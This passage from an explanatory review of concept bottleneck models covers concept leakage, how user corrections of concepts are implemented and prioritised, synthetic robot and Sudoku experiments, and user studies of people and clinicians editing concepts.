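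Researchers can test the critics' claim by measuring the difference. They could train a simple classifier to predict the model's answer from the concept values a user sees, and report how often it predicts that answer correctly on new photographs.

### Why shortcuts are hard to set aside

Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges the concern that leakage makes it easier for a model to rely on misleading features, such as the background, but leaves it out of the argument because shortcut learning affects all deep networks.

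The definition of benign leakage makes this difficult. Sufficiency requires the remainders to preserve all the information about the target that the concepts leave out, and I(Y; X | C) doesn't distinguish a missing concept from a misleading background. If most water birds in the training data appear over water, and the listed concepts don't settle the species, then sufficiency requires the remainders to include the water background, and L_int rewards them for doing so. The result would count as benign as long as the named concepts kept their own contribution.

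Restricting the information that reaches the predictor also gave bottleneck models their modest advantage on TravelingBirds, where the backgrounds changed between training and testing. A channel with 500 unnamed units could carry information about the forest path or the sky directly to the predictor, and reviewing the concept list would not reveal it. The bird experiment used the ordinary test photographs, whose backgrounds resemble those in training, so it can't show how much of the 73.3% depends on the backgrounds. Repeating the comparison on TravelingBirds would show how much does.

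## Correcting concepts when the model is in use

Confirming a concept that a model has already predicted correctly can change its answer, as with the dog's fur, because the intervention replaces the detector's exact value. The effect of a concept intervention therefore depends on the replacement value.

### What to put in place of the detector's output

If the target predictor receives probabilities, the user's answer replaces the predicted value with 0 or 1. If it receives unbounded scores, Koh and colleagues use the 95th percentile of the concept's training scores when the user marks the concept as present, and the 5th percentile when the user marks it as absent.

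The rule works poorly for rare concepts. If an attribute appears in 10% of photographs and the detector ranks the photographs perfectly, the 95th percentile is a typical score for a bird that has the attribute. If the attribute is found in only ten of the 200 species, or 5%, the 95th percentile lies near the border between birds with it and birds without it, so a correction to "present" enters the model as a doubtful score. Koh and colleagues suspect that this makeshift rule partly explains why corrections helped their joint and sequential bird models less than the independent one. A joint model that passed on probabilities responded better to corrections.

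To correct a concept in a concept embedding model, a user selects the concept's "present" or "absent" vector. This works only if the target predictor uses the difference between the two vectors.

Stochastic CBMs also work with scores, and the score for a probability of exactly 1 is infinite, so a correction uses a probability just short of 1. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this rule with the percentile rule and two others, and none was best for every model. For one model, accuracy averaged over the whole run, from no corrections to all of them, was 97.1% with probabilities just short of 1 and 90.4% with percentiles.

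### Which concept to check first

Checking all 112 attributes on every photograph is impractical. For the knees, Koh and colleagues corrected the concepts in a fixed order chosen using validation data. For the birds, they picked groups of related attributes at random, so one answer about wing colour set every wing-colour attribute.

A fixed order takes no account of the image. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead give every unchecked concept a score for the image at hand:

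score = α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost.

Uncertainty is the entropy of the detector's prediction. Influence is the expected change in the probability of the current answer once the concept's true value is known. Cost reflects how hard that value is to get, and for chest x-rays it was set at 1, 3 or 10 after consulting specialists. The three weights are tuned on validation data. On one bird photograph, the fixed order selected bill shape and wing colour, which the model could mostly detect already, while the new method selected the colour under the tail, which was in shadow. With five questions, the new method gained 5–10% in accuracy over the competing methods. An order chosen with knowledge of the right answer did noticeably better, so the method could still be improved.

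Their measure of influence can be zero even when the answer depends on the concept. Suppose the detector gives "black wing" a 50% chance, and the current answer has a probability of 0.6, which would rise to 0.9 if the wing is black and fall to 0.3 if it isn't. The average of 0.9 and 0.3 is 0.6, so the expected change is zero. Skirzyński and colleagues avoid this by computing the probability that a check will change the model's answer, which here is 50% if another answer becomes more probable when the current one falls to 0.3.

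Even simple rules for choosing which concepts to check can save many corrections. Hoffmann and colleagues cite earlier results in which checking the most uncertain concept first halved the target error after 12 corrections on average, compared with 43 when concepts were checked in random order.

### Passing a correction on to related concepts

Correcting one concept in a stochastic CBM also updates related ones. For several corrections at once, let S be the corrected concepts and R the rest. The expected scores of the rest then become

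μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (η_S − μ_S),

where μ holds the original average scores, η_S the corrected ones, Σ_RS the covariances between the two sets and Σ_SS those within S. The inverse stops the model from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose "black wing", "black back" and "black crown" each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a covariance of 0.8. Raising the wing's score by 2 raises the crown's by 1.6. Raising both the wing's and the back's by 2 raises the crown's by 1.78, not 3.2, because the back was already likely to be black once the wing was.

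Adding such a covariance to a finished bird model increased the average accuracy over a run of corrections from 95.5% to 96.8%. The order in which concepts were checked mattered more, since the same plain CBM averaged only 89.3% when the order was random. A mistaken correction would presumably spread to related concepts too, but these experiments included no mistaken corrections.

### The results of 2020 and the perfect corrector

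Koh and colleagues showed early on how much corrections could help. In the knee task, replacing the model's predictions for two of the ten findings with their recorded values cut the root mean square error from above 0.4 grades to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, the independently trained model did best. Bird classification also improved substantially, but only after several groups of attributes were corrected, probably because many of the randomly chosen groups were irrelevant.

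One model, the joint knee model with λ = 0.01, got slightly worse after correction. Its concept values had matched the true ones poorly, so its target predictor did not benefit from correct values.

All of these corrections came from the dataset's own labels. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic because they assume that experts never misidentify a concept and that all birds of a species look alike. The second assumption makes full correction almost meaningless on the bird data, because supplying all the species-level labels in effect supplies the answer. The knee labels are a fairer test. Most came from a single radiologist, which Koh and colleagues took as a hint that a radiologist and a model together might do better than either alone, but they said that only careful human studies could show it.

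Even perfect corrections can make correct predictions wrong. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, simulated corrections on the birds fixed 60.7% of the model's errors but made 9.9% of its correct predictions wrong. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.2%, less than half the gain the fixes alone would have produced.

### Robots with a known rule

When correcting concepts on photographs helps less than expected, it is hard to tell whether the labels, the concept list or the model is at fault. Skirzyński and colleagues generated their robot images with a program so that they could identify the cause. Each robot is a "Glorp" or a "Drent". It gets 6 points each for a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears, and 8 for pointy feet. It loses 3 points for knees and 2 for elbows. Robots with more than 16.5 points are nearly always Glorps. The models take images only 32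 pixels wide, in which the knee detector does no better than guessing.

The table gives the accuracy of CBMs with five concept lists, before corrections and after correcting every concept on the robots where a correction seemed likely to matter. An ordinary network got 88% of the robots right. The simulated expert is right 80% of the time on each concept. The language model is given a larger picture of the robot and answers questions about it.

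| Concept list | No corrections | Error-free corrector | Simulated expert | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True concepts | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| Some foot types missing | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| Same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 53.3% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 41.1% |
| Words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% | 58.7% | 49.9% |

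With the true concepts, error-free corrections take the CBM four points past the ordinary network. One correction per robot is almost enough, giving 91.8%.

In the second row, 40% of the test robots have foot shapes that aren't on the concept list, so corrections can't supply those shapes. With every listed concept corrected, the model gets 77% of these robots right and 92% of the rest.

Three architectures that pass more than the listed concepts to the target predictor didn't beat the ordinary network here either. The embedding model had encoded the missing information. A probe trained on robots with the unseen feet predicted from the model's vectors whether the feet were pointy, with 99% accuracy. But probes trained on the familiar feet scored between 30% and 90% on the unseen ones, and the target predictor had also learned only from familiar feet.

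The vectors caused a different problem in a probabilistic CBM, which learns its "present" and "absent" vectors to match the detector. If the detector can't recognise knees, the two vectors are nearly identical, and swapping them has almost no effect. In a version of the task where seven robots in eight were Glorps, this model classified every robot as a Glorp, and one error-free correction per robot left its accuracy at 87.5%. The same correction raised the plain CBM's accuracy from 83.9% to 95.2%.

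Skirzyński and colleagues found that stopping the model from using knees, a reasonable choice when the knee detector does no better than guessing, raised accuracy before corrections. But correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 points instead of about 8, because a person's corrections help most on the concept that the detector can't identify.

### Why true values made some models worse

In the last three rows, correcting the concepts to their true values lowered accuracy. With CLIP's labels, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6%, little better than random guessing.

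Skirzyński and colleagues traced the cause by "correcting" each model with its own answers. Wherever the detector's score favoured "present", the correction was also "present". This replaces the detector's exact score with the standard one without changing any concept's value, so any loss of accuracy must come from removing extra information in the exact score, which is leakage. On the robots that received corrections, the model with CLIP's labels lost 11.3 points in this test, compared with 14.7 when it received true values. The models with the other two machine-made lists lost 7.8 and 5.2 points, whether they received their own answers or true values. The CBM trained on the true concepts lost nothing from its own answers and gained 25.4 points from true values.

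The same thing happened with real images. On a skin-lesion dataset, correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a CBM trained on clinicians' labels from 69.0% to 83.8%. A label-free CBM fell from 69.7% to 60.0% after two corrections, then recovered to 68.8% after all of them. On 25 bird species, the accuracy of a label-free CBM fell from 84.8% to 44.5% in a single run.

### Two correctors with the same accuracy

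The simulated expert and the language model each answered about 80% of the questions correctly on the first two lists. But the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from error-free corrections, while the language model's achieved only 11%. The expert's mistakes were spread evenly, whereas the language model was right only 50% of the time about knees, which needed correcting most often.

To confirm this, Skirzyński and colleagues swapped only the two correctors' answers about knees. On the true concepts, the language model's accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.7% and the expert's fell from 86.0% to 84.0%. Swapping any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points.

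More corrections from the expert also lowered accuracy, from 88.6% after at most one correction per robot to 86.0% after correcting everything. Replacing a detector's output with an answer that is right 80% of the time helps if the detector performs at chance, but hurts if the detector is right 95% of the time. To decide which concepts a user should correct, a builder therefore needs to know both the user's and the detector's accuracy on each concept.

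### Checking Sudoku boards

Corrections can also save labour when a model handles routine cases and passes the doubtful ones to a person. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this on pictures of completed Sudoku boards, half of them valid. Each of the 27 concepts is true if a particular row, column or block contains every digit once, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true.

One wrong concept is enough to make a valid board look invalid. If each detector errs independently with probability ε, the chance of mislabelling a valid board is

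1 − (1 − ε)²⁷.

With ε = 1%, this is 1 − 0.99²⁷ = 24%. The error rates in the experiment were 2.5% on sharp pictures and 7.7% on blurred ones, which give 50% and 89%.

The actual share of boards with a wrong concept was lower, at 25% and 59%, because the errors weren't independent. The model reads the digits first, and one misread digit can make the concepts for its row, column and block all wrong. Estimates based on the digit error rate are closer to the actual shares. With 81 digits per board, an error rate of 0.3% should affect 1 − 0.997⁸¹ = 22% of boards, and a rate of 1.1% should affect 59%.

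The models had to be right on 99% of the boards they decided, and could defer the rest. An ordinary network was confident enough to decide only 2.6% of the sharp boards, while a CBM decided 79.8% without help. To credit a model for its help, Skirzyński and colleagues subtract the average share of the 27 concepts that a person has to check from the share of boards decided:

| Concepts checked per deferred board | Sharp: decided | Sharp: work saved | Blurred: decided | Blurred: work saved |
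| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.8% | 79.8% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| Up to 3 | 84.0% | 81.9% | 70.6% | 66.6% |
| All, if needed | 88.5% | 74.5% | 88.5% | 66.6% |

On sharp boards, the burden of checking everything outweighed the benefit, although results varied widely between runs. About 42% of the deferred boards stayed undecided even with every concept set to its true value. This was due to the learned target predictor, which gave boards that broke just two rules an average 89% chance of being valid. When the rule is known, as it is here, a builder can write it into the model instead of having the model learn it.

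### What happens with real users

Many papers still replace the human corrector with a simulation that fixes every error it is asked about, always uses the right value and is unaffected by boredom. *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* simulates a clinician by replacing every predicted concept with its true value. The "human intervention" test in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) is also simulated. It adds the top concept of the correct class to each image's description, which a user could do only if they already knew the class. This raises accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the classes the model most often got wrong.

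*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study with people. In it, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and 342 sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Each person judged ten items. The model used six concepts and got eight of the ten items right. For the sparrow task, the researchers chose photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible.

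| Help from the model | Emails: people's accuracy | Sparrows: people's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts, which users could change | 83% | 83% |

In the sparrow task, only the people who saw concepts did significantly better than those without help. But being able to change the concepts made no significant difference in either task compared with just seeing them.

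One reason is that people left most errors uncorrected. They changed 22% of the wrong concept values in the emails and 33% in the sparrows, along with 9% and 5% of the right ones. At the email rates, users would change more right values than wrong ones if the detector were wrong less than 29% of the time. Some of these changes may have been experiments. Whether an email applies "time pressure" is also partly a matter of opinion, unlike whether a sparrow has a striped chest.

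About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them, accuracy on the sparrows was 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the model's answer. But those who used the feature may have been more careful to begin with. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding the same kind of people made no difference for the emails. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since care may help only where the concepts are easy to see. People who made changes also rated the model lower on whether it could outperform a novice, perhaps because they had seen its mistakes.

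Corrections by experts have been tested less. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 dermatology clinicians to diagnose ten skin images each, with help from a model that was right on seven of them. Seven of the clinicians made 93 changes to the concepts, about half of them apparently to see how the model would respond. Only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. The changes mostly improved the accuracy of the concept values or left it unchanged, but the model's diagnoses generally didn't improve.

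In a parallel study with 104 blackjack players, changing a poor model's concepts made its suggested moves more accurate or made no difference, while changing a good model's concepts tended to make its moves less accurate. Players who changed concepts also agreed with the model more often, sometimes when they shouldn't have. Among the clinicians, those who made changes were right 78.6% of the time, and those who didn't were right 78.0% of the time. With so few people, the true difference could easily be several points in either direction.
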